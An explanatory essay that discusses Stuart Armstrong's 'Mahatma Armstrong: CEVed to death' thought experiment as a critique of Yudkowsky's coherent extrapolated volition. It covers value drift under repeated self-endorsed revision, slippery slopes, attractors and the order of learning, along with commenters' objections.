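# "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death" and value drift under repeated extrapolation

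## Coherent extrapolated volition and Armstrong's seven steps

*Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* is a short essay that Stuart Armstrong published on 6 June 2013 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. Armstrong was then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on threats to humanity's survival, particularly AI, as Danaylov noted in *Stuart Armstrong* (2014), the introduction to a podcast interview. In the essay, he imagines changing his own values step by step, each time in a direction he approves of at that moment, until he wants to destroy all life.

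Armstrong wrote "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death" as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. Under CEV, the AI would estimate what people would want if they had better information, thought more clearly and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would then act where those improved wishes agree, rather than simply carry out people's present instructions. Armstrong doubts the extrapolation step, which means working out what a person would value after a specified series of improvements to knowledge, reasoning or character. His story describes one way this could go wrong, through value drift, which is change in what someone values that accumulates over repeated revisions. The "Mahatma" in the title alludes to an older LessWrong parable in which Gandhi agrees, a little at a time, to become more willing to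 murder.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with the difference between what a person asks for and what that person wants. Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done as he said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. If an AI powerful enough to remake the world obeyed people's wishes literally, every mistaken belief behind those wishes would affect the result, as with the genies of folklore.

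Besides lacking facts, people have wishes that contradict one another, which Yudkowsky calls muddle. For example, a person might want a banana whenever he lacks one and not want it once he has it. People also change their minds about morality, so writing today's convictions into a permanent system could preserve today's errors. Yudkowsky later used the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have given the world an eternity of glorious deaths in combat if they had built such an AI and programmed in their own ideals directly. He saw no reason to think that modern programmers would avoid comparable mistakes, so he wanted the AI to work out where people's own thinking would lead them.

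His formula describes what humans would want given four separate adjustments: if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer.

"Knew more" covers the example of Fred and the boxes. "Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time. For example, after another week of thought, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better.

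The clause about the people we wished we were matters most for Armstrong's story. It brings in meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more patient or less envious. Yudkowsky's example is again Fred, who has now decided to kill a man named Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Suppose an AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and that his talk of protecting others is rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The example is persuasive partly because Fred already rejects, in principle, the specific motive that the extrapolation removes.

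"Growing up together" means the AI should model people as they influence one another. Yudkowsky did not want it to predict what each person would become after years alone in a padded cell.

The rest of the formula limits what the AI may do with its predictions. It acts where the extrapolations converge and where people's wishes reinforce one another more than they conflict. It leaves options open where humanity's course is still unpredictable. Under the final two clauses, a person's volition should include only the desires that person would want included, and humanity's improved wishes may rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

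Yudkowsky also described what the AI would be approximating by imagining that new knowledge is inserted into a person's mind, that the person thinks for a year, and that we then see what opinions he holds after fifty years of growing up. A person could also ask what definition of wisdom he would choose if he knew more and thought faster, put the same question to the wiser person who results, and continue until the answers stop changing. He can't start by asking what he would choose if he were wiser, because that question already presupposes a definition of wisdom. Each round adds to what Yudkowsky calls distance, which measures how hard it would be to explain the outcome to the person as he is now. At short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, at medium distance he would first need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the outcome incomprehensible.

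So when Armstrong has each version of himself choose the next, he is using a form of extrapolation that the original proposal describes. But his last version fits the scale of distance rather badly. Yudkowsky reserves the far end for volitions that baffle the present self rather than outrage it, and a reader can easily understand Armstrong's final values and still find them monstrous.

### One person and many

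CEV involves two operations that are easy to confuse: extrapolating one person's values, and finding coherence among the extrapolated values of many people. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, covers the first separately. In its example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has none, though it does have lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade, guessing that the friend would want it, has extrapolated the friend's volition in a small way.

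When there are many people to serve, coherence in the 2004 proposal means strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement from others. Yudkowsky did not intend a simple majority vote, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. He also wanted the starting procedure to be collective, because he thought a collective procedure could later hand decisions over to individuals, while a system of separate individual volitions would have no way to redesign the rules between them.

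In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later Arbital page, Yudkowsky restates CEV as doing what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or could modify themselves. The AI would act on these wants only to the extent that most of those people would then agree. He proposes CEV only for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated goal, and he recommends that a project's first AI carry out limited tasks instead.

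A common worry about CEV is that other people's improved wishes might outvote one's own, but Armstrong sees no reason to trust the extrapolated volition of humanity, or even his own. The search for coherence does not obviously help, because it works on whatever the individual extrapolations produce. If most people drifted in the same bad direction, their agreement would count as coherence. Contact with other people might still make a difference, since people who grow up together can talk one another out of bad changes, whereas the man in Armstrong's story revises himself alone.

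### From Armstrong 1 to Armstrong 7

Armstrong numbers the versions of himself. Armstrong 1 is the actual man, who already cares about other people and would like his next version to value them more. A commenter, buybuydandavis, objected that wanting to "be more altruistic" is self-absorbed and has little to do with the people who need help. Armstrong replied that he wanted to act on his altruistic desires more often, relative to his selfish ones, and to feel more strongly about the outcomes he already ranked higher intellectually. The chain therefore starts from a meta-preference that many readers would share.

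Armstrong 2 has the greater concern for others that Armstrong 1 hoped for, and he wants still more. He makes himself a perfectly altruistic utilitarian towards humans, which means he aims at the greatest total welfare and gives his own welfare no extra weight. He also increases his concern for animals.

Armstrong 3 now cares about all humans impartially and about animals to a lesser degree, and he begins to wonder what justifies the difference. He finds no good reason to value humans more, so he decides to extend his altruism equally to all sentient creatures, meaning those that can feel.

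Nobody has defined sentience clearly, and it seems to Armstrong 4 an arbitrary place to draw a line. So he extends his concern to all living things, which would include plants and bacteria.

Armstrong 5 has the same kind of difficulty with the boundary of life, since viruses don't fit well on either side. He stops using life as the test and decides to value all worthwhile things, reasoning that art and beauty are surely worth something too. Lifeless objects now matter to him for their own sake.

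Armstrong 6 then has to say what makes a thing worthwhile. He reflects that there may be art in everything and that anything may be beautiful to the right observer, so he makes himself value everything.

Armstrong 7 lives with the result and is in turmoil because animals prey on other animals and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that morality requires him to try to wipe out every living thing and then to keep the surviving objects in a world where nothing changes.

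Some readers could not see why valuing everything should lead to wiping out life. The commenter leplen argued that valuing a thing means ranking it above other things, so a person who values everything in effect values nothing. Armstrong answered that his seventh version does not value literally everything. This version values objects and beings and dislikes their destruction, so he still has preferences. That dislike also motivates his plan, since living things do the destroying. It does not explain why he accepts so much destruction at the start, and the story never shows him weighing that destruction against the destruction he wants to prevent. Another commenter, passive_fist, thought that a superintelligence that cared about everything would sooner confine life to its home planet than wipe it out, because the genetic information in living things took billions of years to accumulate. Armstrong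 did not defend the details. He invited the reader to substitute some other value drift, and elsewhere in the discussion he called the example purely illustrative.

Unlike Fred, who would learn something by opening the box, none of the seven versions learns a fact that the previous one lacked. They change because they want to be better and grow uncomfortable with one boundary after another. For this reason, the commenter bogdanb wondered whether the story was about CEV at all, having understood CEV to mean what people would want if they were much smarter. Armstrong replied that it also means what we would want if we were more the person we wanted to be. The 2004 formula supports him, but Yudkowsky meant its clauses to work together. Armstrong's story mostly tests this one clause, and he says almost nothing about how greater knowledge and intelligence would affect the chain.

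### What Armstrong claims

Armstrong's thesis is more modest than the story's ending might suggest. He says that his extrapolated volition could perfectly well follow a scenario like this one. He explicitly claims only that such a drift is possible, not that it is inevitable, and he puts no probability on it.

Armstrong's reason is that someone may trust the person he wants to be to do the right things without trusting that person to want to become the right person in turn, especially several levels in. Endorsement here means one version's approval of another's values. Armstrong 1 endorses the values he hopes to find in Armstrong 2. But he has not endorsed the values of Armstrong 5, which would result from a series of choices made by people other than himself.

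The possibility of such drift is enough for Armstrong to want his initial values to dominate when there is a large conflict between them and the extrapolated ones. He gives Armstrong 7's values no credit for having originated in his own, just as he would give no credit to values that someone had put into him by torture. His position still leaves room for change. Someone who held it could accept plenty of correction from a better-informed version of himself, including correction he did not expect or enjoy, and would refuse only when the conflict became large. Armstrong does not say how large the conflict must be or how an AI should measure it.

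Armstrong's argument does not depend on the process ending in concern for rocks. He mentions that it might instead leave him a negative utilitarian or completely indifferent. Negative utilitarianism is the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and in its strictest form only suffering counts. A painless end to all sentient life would then be better than any future that contained pain, so a strict negative utilitarian could favor much the same act as Armstrong 7, but out of compassion for living things rather than for the sake of objects. A completely indifferent person would have no preference between outcomes, and an AI that served him would have nothing to aim at. When leplen remarked that valuing everything amounts to valuing nothing, Armstrong agreed that this was "another attractor", a set of values that repeated revision may reach from many different starting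 points and then settle on.

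## How approved steps add up to a rejected result

The Gandhi parable behind Armstrong's title appears in Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), an essay on when people have good reason to fear a slippery slope. Gandhi refuses to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, even for $1 million, because he doesn't want people to die. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. With 99% of his pacifism left, he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. So he takes the pill, and then he gets the same offer again.

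Suppose that Gandhi, thinking calmly at the start, would choose to stop after five pills, because 95% of his pacifism is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals. The Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth pill has only 95% of the original pacifism, minds a little less about losing more, and would be comfortable at 90%. If every version of him tolerates losing another five points, the process continues until Gandhi is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

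One reader noted that the pill, strictly speaking, removes percentage points, so a hundred pills would leave no reluctance. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018), which applies the parable to AI systems that revise themselves, instead has each version keep 95% of what the previous one had. Two rounds then leave 90.25% of the original, and fourteen leave just under half. Under this rule the reluctance never reaches zero, but it soon falls below any level the original would have accepted.

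Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, a line that a person commits in advance not to cross. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The commitment has to hold even when he later wants to break it, since the 95% Gandhi would like to put the fence at 90%. It also helps if the line is easy to recognise. In Alexander's example of playing a computer game late at night, ten more minutes always seem worthwhile, so he recommends deciding early in the evening to stop at midnight, because it is a round number.

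Another reader thought that foresight would be enough to protect Gandhi. He can predict that a 95% Gandhi would accept the next five pills, and a 90% Gandhi the five after that, so he can treat the first pill as a decision about the whole series. *Schelling Shifts* is about agents that change a trait without foreseeing that their next version will be more willing to change it further.

Gandhi takes the pills for money. He regards each loss of pacifism as bad and would stop if the payments stopped. Armstrong changes because he has a meta-preference for being more altruistic, so he regards the change itself as good. Each pill weakens the reluctance that might have kept Gandhi from taking another, whereas becoming more altruistic strengthens the wish that led Armstrong to change.

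This makes a fence harder to set up. Gandhi knows which trait he is selling and can count the pills. Armstrong 1 has no obvious reason to stop at any particular amount of altruism, since a little more would seem better. He would also have trouble foreseeing the later steps, because they come from puzzles about animals, sentience and life that he takes up only after he has changed.

People can also move a long way because each step changes what they compare the next one with. The law professor Eugene Volokh gives an example from gun control in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*. Where the law allows all handguns, a total handgun ban may look like a large step compared with a ban on small, cheap ones. Once the narrow ban is in force, the total ban becomes the middle option between keeping that ban and banning all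 firearms. Similarly, equal concern for plants would look extreme to Armstrong 1, but it is the next step for Armstrong 4, who already cares equally about every creature that can feel.

### A toy model of endorsement

A toy model illustrates this mechanism without the details of the story, using numbers that are not Armstrong's. In it, a person's values lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and each version of the person endorses a successor whose values are at most 15 points from its own. Armstrong 1 starts at 0, and each version moves as far as it can in the same direction.

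| Version | Position | Distance from previous version | Distance from Armstrong 1 | Does Armstrong 1 endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | 0 | – | 0 | Yes |
| Armstrong 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Armstrong 3 | 30 | 15 | 30 | No |
| Armstrong 4 | 45 | 15 | 45 | No |
| Armstrong 5 | 60 | 15 | 60 | No |
| Armstrong 6 | 75 | 15 | 75 | No |
| Armstrong 7 | 90 | 15 | 90 | No |

Each version approves of the next, but Armstrong 1 approves of only one later version, Armstrong 2. The seven versions form 21 pairs, and the two versions accept each other's values in only six of those pairs.

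Endorsement is not transitive here. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C, as "taller than" does. "Tastes the same as" is not transitive, because someone may be unable to tell coffee with seven grams of sugar from coffee with eight, or eight from nine, and still taste the difference between seven and nine.

Smaller steps only slow the process down. If each version tolerated a change of 7.5 points, Armstrong would need twelve changes instead of six to reach 90. With any tolerance above zero, he will eventually cross the whole scale if he keeps changing in the same direction.

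How far a person drifts depends heavily on whether the changes go in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, on a scale with room in both directions, six changes of 15 points would leave a person about 28 points from the start on average, and the chance of all six going up would be one in 64. Armstrong's chain has a steady direction because each version inherits much the same wish. Someone who wanted more altruism one year and more independence the next would drift less far and might turn back.

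The model also makes approval depend on distance alone, but a person may accept a distant view after hearing a good argument for it, or reject a nearby view that rests on a mistake. So it matters whether the versions of Armstrong have good reasons for their changes.

### The quality of the steps

Armstrong first strengthens a concern he already has, then widens its scope. Next he erases one boundary after another because he finds each vague or arbitrary. Finally, Armstrong 7 changes no values and only chooses a drastic means to an end he already has.

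The commenter elharo thought that the word "altruism" obscured the move from caring more to caring about more things. Elharo argued that altruism needs some further basis that determines whom it covers. If the aim is to increase pleasure and avoid pain, altruism covers humans and higher animals but not viruses, plants or rocks, so someone with that aim would have no reason to go beyond Armstrong 4.

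Philosophers distinguish causal slippery slopes from logical ones, as Hugh LaFollette's *Living on a Slippery Slope* does. On a causal slope, one step makes people more likely to take the next. On a logical slope, the reason for one step seems to be an equally good reason for the next. Gandhi's slope is causal, since having 95% of his pacifism gives him no argument for having 90%. Armstrong's boundary steps look more like a logical slope, because if the line around sentience is too vague to justify unequal treatment, the line around life seems too vague as well, and someone who rejects that reasoning at one boundary can reject it at every other.

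Two commenters did reject it. One, bartimaeus, pointed out that a vague boundary does not make everything on either side of it equal. There may be no exact point at which a mind becomes sentient, but living things can still differ in how sentient they are. This commenter expected Armstrong 4 to respond to the problem by making himself smarter and looking for a better way to decide how much each creature should count. The other, leplen, added that value itself comes in degrees. A shopper who wants two brands of cereal and also wants to keep his money can still choose, and he doesn't burn down the store because he can't have everything. According to leplen, Armstrong questions the division between living and non-living things but never his own division between things that get his altruism and things that don't.

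These objections defeat the boundary steps as Armstrong wrote them. If concern comes in degrees, a virus can count for very little, and doubts about whether it is alive are no reason to give it the same weight as a dog. But values can still drift when concern comes in degrees, because the weights can rise gradually and very small weights add up. There are roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth and about 10^10 humans. Someone who gave each bacterium a billionth of a billionth of a human's weight would still value all bacteria together about a hundred times as much as humanity.

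The commenter moridinamael objected to Armstrong 5's decision to value all worthwhile things. "Worthwhile" means much the same as "valuable", so Armstrong 5 has resolved to value whatever is valuable. That gives him no way to decide what to value, and it leaves Armstrong 6 free to include everything. CEV is supposed to raise intelligence, so moridinamael expected each version to be better at spotting such errors. A more careful Armstrong 5 might have said that beauty has value even when nobody is there to enjoy it. That view, which some philosophers hold, doesn't imply that everything is beautiful.

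The plan to destroy all life is probably the weakest part of the chain. Even lukstafi, who went along with the story as far as Armstrong 6, objected that Armstrong 7 needs a justification before he starts destroying things.

Armstrong's reply that readers could substitute another drift works fairly well against complaints about single steps. He needs only one possible chain, and endorsement can fail to be transitive even in a chain that doesn't involve rocks. A chain ending in negative utilitarianism could avoid the faults the commenters found. For example, a person might wish to feel other people's suffering more keenly, and each successor might then find that happiness makes up for a little less suffering. That change is gradual throughout and doesn't rely on a vague boundary or a circular standard.

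In a 2019 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong called the story "one of many possible narratives" and told a shorter variant, in which the protagonist ends up removing humans because they can damage mountains. In his view, each version of the protagonist had improved itself by its own idea of compassion, and nobody had checked the result against what compassion meant to the first version.

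Armstrong's answer is less effective against an objection that applies to every chain of steps. If better reasoners make fewer bad moves, as moridinamael expected, any substitute chain will run into the same difficulty. A reader who finds a mistake in the story has not yet seen sound steps lead to a terrible result. DanielLC made this objection, arguing that if an extrapolated opinion is the product of chaotic drift, someone has done the extrapolation wrong. On that view, Armstrong has identified a likely kind of error. That seems fair, but it leaves open how anyone would tell errors from insights, since each version of Armstrong would presumably have called his own revision an insight.

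bogdanb's doubt is also general. When Armstrong answered that CEV includes becoming more the person we want to be, bogdanb asked whether the one doing the wanting is the present person or a much smarter version of that person. bogdanb thought that CEV meant the smarter version while Armstrong's story used the present one. Armstrong did not reply. An anonymous commenter doubted that the two differ, because people's present idea of who they want to be is so poorly defined that only a greater intelligence could work out what they meant.

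In the 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky extrapolates Fred's hope of becoming a celestial being who hates nobody, and specifies that the desire grows stronger even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth. This favors bogdanb, because Armstrong 1's wish to be more altruistic is never tested that way. It might survive such a test, or it might change once he better understood what he was asking for. Still, more knowledge would not necessarily stop the drift, because it is hard to say which fact about viruses or rocks would settle how much they matter.

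### Many starting points, few endpoints

In the comments, Armstrong raised a further worry that does not depend on any particular chain. He suggested looking at the attractors of the extrapolation process, the sets of values it tends to settle on. If there are only a few, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do. cousin_it replied that people might instead converge because objective morality exists and they are all discovering the same truth. Armstrong answered that if there were ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors, moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, would certainly be wrong, but the process would clearly be flawed.

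Information theory can measure how much of the starting point survives. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all ten trillion starting points are equally likely, specifying one of them takes log₂(10^13), or about 43 bits. Specifying one of a thousand endpoints takes at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. So at least 33 of the 43 bits that distinguish a person at the start are lost by the end, and on average ten billion different starting points lead to each endpoint. The loss is greater if some endpoints are more common than others. If half of all starting points led to one attractor and the rest were spread evenly over the other 999, the endpoint would carry only about 6 bits.

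Losing information about the starting point does not necessarily count against the process. gjm thought it perfectly plausible that there would be many fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. Most optimization processes have at most a discrete set of acceptable endpoints, even when they can begin from infinitely many places. If pupils begin a sum with different wrong guesses and all reach the right answer, information about their guesses is lost, but nobody minds. Counting the bits lost does not show whether the process removed errors or values that a person had reason to keep.

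TheWakalix answered that Armstrong's problem was probably with there being multiple attractors, which fits the numbers he chose. A single endpoint could mean that everyone had found the moral truth, and trillions could mean that people had each developed their own values. A thousand endpoints fit neither account very well, because people who complete the process still disagree, yet little remains of what made them different at the start. However, another commenter, Larks, suggested that morality could be disjunctive, which would allow for several right answers. A thousand good endpoints would then not be a problem. Showing that the process is flawed therefore requires looking at the endpoints themselves, not just counting them.

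In a 2019 interview, Armstrong gave a reason to expect poor results from seeking reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising preferences and meta-preferences until they fit together. He argued that the easy way to get there is to have very simple or completely flat preferences, since these contain little that could conflict. Pushing for equilibrium therefore pushes a person towards simplicity, and they may lose preferences worth keeping. The chain of changes in "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death" follows this pattern. Nearly every change removes a distinction, such as the one between humans and animals or between living things and objects, and none adds one.

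Armstrong approaches the same problem in *Values determined by “stopping” properties* (2018) by asking when an extrapolation ends. A stopping criterion is local if it depends only on the situation at the end, such as whether the current version of the person still wants to change. People living in drowsy hedonism who do not want to change would meet that criterion.

Armstrong illustrates the danger with a game in which two players start with the same high number and take turns adjusting their own. When neither wants to continue, each receives their number in euros, and the player with the strictly lower number gets two euros extra. Slightly undercutting the other player brings an immediate gain of almost two euros, so greedy and short-sighted players keep doing it until both numbers are near zero. If they had started higher, they would have lost more. These players can regret the result because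 they still hold the standards they began with, but Armstrong 7 no longer holds the standards by which he would regret his.

A commenter named Kaj replied that values can end up far from where they started without ending up bad. Kaj would not want to lose the wish for less intense suffering in the world. But if his descendants gave up nature, literature and democracy for something utterly incomprehensible, he would be fine with that as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. Armstrong answered that Kaj valued those things for himself and not necessarily for everyone, so descendants who lacked them would not be far from his values. In the toy model, someone also has to decide which differences count before placing Armstrong 7 at 90.

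CEV has a rule of leaving options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. This would help if Armstrong 7's values were only one of many sets of values people might end up with. Yudkowsky accepted that extrapolating a person's wish to be better can make the outcome less predictable, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become may affect millions of other decisions. But the rule would not apply if nearly everyone's revisions converged on the same bad values, because the outcome would then be predictable.

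## Whether the first self or the last self should decide

Armstrong denies that Armstrong 7's values have any claim on the man who began the chain, even though each version chose the next. He draws a comparison to torture, which he is fairly sure could get him to accept any system of values.

He then imagines an opponent who objects that the two cases are completely different, because Armstrong 7's values lie at the end of the path Armstrong would want to follow anyway if he could control his own motives and had learned and grown more. Armstrong thanks the opponent for the warning and replies that, now that he knows where the path ends, he must change the path he would want to follow. He isn't sure whether to give up becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives, or wanting to grow and learn. All three sound good to him, but he has to give something up if they lead to Armstrong 7.

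### Torture and chosen change

The torture comparison shows that values can develop out of a person's earlier values without having any of their authority. It doesn't show that Armstrong 7's values lack that authority, because a torture victim never agrees to the process and someone else chooses the result, whereas Armstrong 1 hoped to become Armstrong 2.

Consent matters less further along the chain, because Armstrong 5's agreement binds Armstrong 1 only if Armstrong 5 has authority over him, and that authority is in dispute. A man who freely tries an addictive drug may also choose every later dose, but few people would conclude that his priorities as an addict determine what was good for him all along.

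Besides lacking consent, torture is defective because, as Armstrong says, it could produce any values at all. The victim's new beliefs depend on what the torturer wants, and their merits hardly matter. Nobody can use a sound argument, by contrast, to support just any conclusion. So whether extrapolation resembles torture depends partly on how easily the same procedure could have given the same man quite different values.

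Armstrong's answer to his imagined opponent is stronger than it may look, because CEV asks what people would want if they knew more, and a better-informed Armstrong would know where his path leads. A proper extrapolation would have to include his reaction to Armstrong 7, so he may not want to follow the path in the story. But then he has to inspect the end of the revised path, and perhaps revise that one too. If he rejects every path whose end he now dislikes, he can only finish with values he already approves of. Armstrong avoids that extreme by letting his initial values dominate only when the conflict is large.

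### The moral progress objection

Lukas_Gloor, a commenter on Armstrong's post, compared Armstrong 1 to a white man in the eighteenth century who rejects an argument for giving black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man finds that conclusion absurd only because he has false beliefs about the world. In Gloor's view, Armstrong 1 likewise should have no say in the final result until he has gone through all the arguments. He may not realise that his own values, followed consistently, lead to something even stranger. Gloor agreed that if CEV produced the chain in the post, something would almost certainly have gone wrong, but he based this on the reasoning at each step, not on the ending.

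Gloor added that he had never seen a view without highly counterintuitive conclusions in population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people. Another commenter, Pablo, replied that Gloor never would, because there are proofs that every such theory violates at least one very intuitive requirement. This helps Gloor's case, because if every consistent theory has some shocking implication, finding one in Armstrong 7's values is not enough to dismiss them.

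Still, an ending can be evidence about the steps that led to it. A student who derives 1 = 2 knows the derivation contains a mistake even before finding it. Suppose, for illustration, that Armstrong 1 thinks each of the six changes has an independent 95% chance of being sound. The chance that all six are sound is then 0.95⁶, or about 74%. He then learns that the chain ends in a wish to destroy all life. If he thinks 1% of sound chains and 20% of faulty chains would end somewhere so horrifying, Bayes' rule lowers his confidence that this chain is sound to about 12%. If he raises the figure for sound chains to 10% and keeps the figure for faulty chains at 20%, his confidence falls only to about 58%.

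So Armstrong 1 can doubt the whole chain without identifying the bad step, but how strongly he can doubt it depends on how often good reasoning leads people to conclusions that horrify them. The man in Gloor's example would have underestimated how often this happens. History seems to be the obvious place to look for a better estimate.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why history is an unreliable guide here. People today got their values from the same processes that produced modern values in general, so naturally the past looks like progress to them. The essay suggests explanations for changing views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women that have little to do with better moral thinking, though it doesn't deny that those views have improved. For example, liberal values may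 happen to suit industrial economies, or countries may have become more alike because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people who held them would presumably see their history as progress too.

Gloor's example therefore persuades readers partly because they already agree with its ending. The same is true of an analogy from Vratko_Polak, who accepted that CEV is a slippery slope but thought it was meant to slope upwards. Vratko_Polak imagined children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and who look for a safe way to prevent this "problem of growing up". Adults find the children's fear a little comic, but they are judging by the values they grew into. Vratko_Polak would let the extrapolation continue as long as each version was more competent,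 moral and responsible. This assumes that someone can recognise a more moral version without first settling whose morality to use.

CAE_Jones doubted that growing up changes values that much, since many adults care about jobs and bank accounts only to keep the quality of life they had as children. Armstrong took the analogy more seriously, replying that he and his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had discussed whether it would be moral, or even required, to allow "superbabies", beings with adult intelligence and children's preferences.

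### What would make an extrapolation correct

DanielLC objects that bad drift only shows that someone has extrapolated wrongly. On this view, neither the first self nor the last self would decide. When his opinion on animal rights differs from his extrapolated opinion, he assumes that the person he wants to be knows something he doesn't, perhaps about what sentience is. He then wonders whether wanting his extrapolated values to prevail just means that they are his current values.

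Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true. One popular view in metaethics is that a thing is valuable for a person if an improved version of that person would value it. Philosophers call the improved version's values the person's idealized values. The view is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about what matters to them without requiring moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone cares about. For example, a woman who gives her savings to a guru is making a mistake by her own standards if she would stop on learning that he was a fraud.

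But someone still has to define the improvement. If no moral truth exists apart from the procedure, nobody can choose a procedure by checking whether it finds the truth. Giving the person all the facts is a seemingly neutral definition that handles the guru case, but a mind able to hold all the facts would be so unlike a human one that it is hard to see why a human should defer to its tastes. Facts also don't settle how much weight compassion should have against beauty when a person values both and the two conflict.

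The definition therefore needs more detail, such as how calm or imaginative the improved person is and how readily he gives up a firm intuition for a general principle. If the person's present attitudes determine those details, the first self still decides indirectly, and nobody can correct a mistake he makes about the method. If his improved attitudes determine them, one must already know how to improve him. Yudkowsky noticed the same circularity when he considered how to define wisdom. The last self's approval doesn't help much either, because Armstrong 7 would presumably approve of the process that produced him, and so might the victim of a sufficiently thorough torturer.

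Some proposals for safe AI would give a person, or a simulated copy of one, thousands of years to think before making an important decision. More time clearly helps with a specific problem if the thinker can recognise a solution, but someone who spends it on morality may change his idea of what counts as a solution. He would also have to decide whom to talk to, whether to alter his own mind and when to stop. If he protects a few convictions from revision, he will probably end up near where he started and keep any errors in those convictions. He may learn more by protecting none, but he can't be sure his original self would accept the result.

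If several equally good improvements of the same man produce versions who disagree, he could treat them as advisers. If nearly all of them would refuse to destroy all life, he has a good reason to refuse as well, even if they agree on little else. He would still decide how far to trust them. The commenter lukstafi would have welcomed that, since he considered developing one's own values an essential part of being a person, which nobody can entirely hand over to others. He also cited the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who pointed out that a person may care about having chosen a preference of her own free will. An AI that correctly predicted her choice and acted on it would still deprive her of making it herself.

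### The order of learning

Even a person happy to defer to a better-informed self would have to ask how that self became better informed. A commenter called seed pointed out that a human brain can't hold all knowledge about the universe, so the AI has to choose what to tell the person and in what order. For example, seed might care more about other people after a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories of people mistreating one another.

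The order can matter even if the person hears everything. For example, someone might start at 50 on a scale of concern for others that runs from 0 to 100. Each heartwarming story moves him 1% of the remaining distance towards 100, and each nasty story moves him 1% of the remaining distance towards 0. If he hears a hundred heartwarming stories first, he rises to about 82, and a hundred nasty ones then bring him down to 30. If he hears the nasty stories first, he ends at 70. Alternating them leaves him close to 50. He hears the same 200 stories each time, so the question of what he would value with full information has no single answer.

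*The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay about extended moral reflection, describes the same effect in real learning. A person who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy will understand the second partly through the first, and might not judge every idea fairly even with greater intelligence and a perfect memory. The essay also compares moral judgments about very unfamiliar situations to extending a trend line far beyond the data. NancyLebovitz had raised a related doubt in the comments on Armstrong's post, saying that if values come from experience, there must be a limit to how far anyone can extrapolate about experiences a person has never had.

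This path dependence makes the torture comparison more convincing. If the same man can end up at 30 or 70 depending on the order of the stories, whoever arranges them has some of the torturer's control over the outcome, though the man may feel throughout that he is learning freely. This is true even if the arranger means no harm and doesn't know that the order matters.

### Whether reflection leads people to agree

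If reflection led everyone to the same values by many different routes, the order of learning would matter much less. Forethought argues in an essay that, under reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

Present agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost everyone values health, but partly because health helps with almost any other aim. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied desires can both support curing diseases. With much better technology, they would want different things, because the most pleasurable possible life might be unchanging bliss with hardly any desires. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. Its president reported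 a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. If each keeps a steady direction, walking a hundred times as far puts them a hundred times as far apart, whereas if they turn at random after every step, the distance between them typically grows only about tenfold. Either way, more reflection produces more disagreement unless something draws the walkers together. Armstrong's worry about attractors is nearly the opposite, that too many people will end up in too few places.

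The essay predicts that AI will remove many factual errors and reasoning mistakes, and that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from different points. But people who make no such mistakes may still reach different conclusions if they begin with different values and trust different ways of reflecting. Will MacAskill, a co-author of the essay, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. He now puts it at 5 to 10%. The essay presents partial agreement, combined with trade and compromise, as more promising than everyone reaching the same view.

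### Would a cruel man's reflection turn out well?

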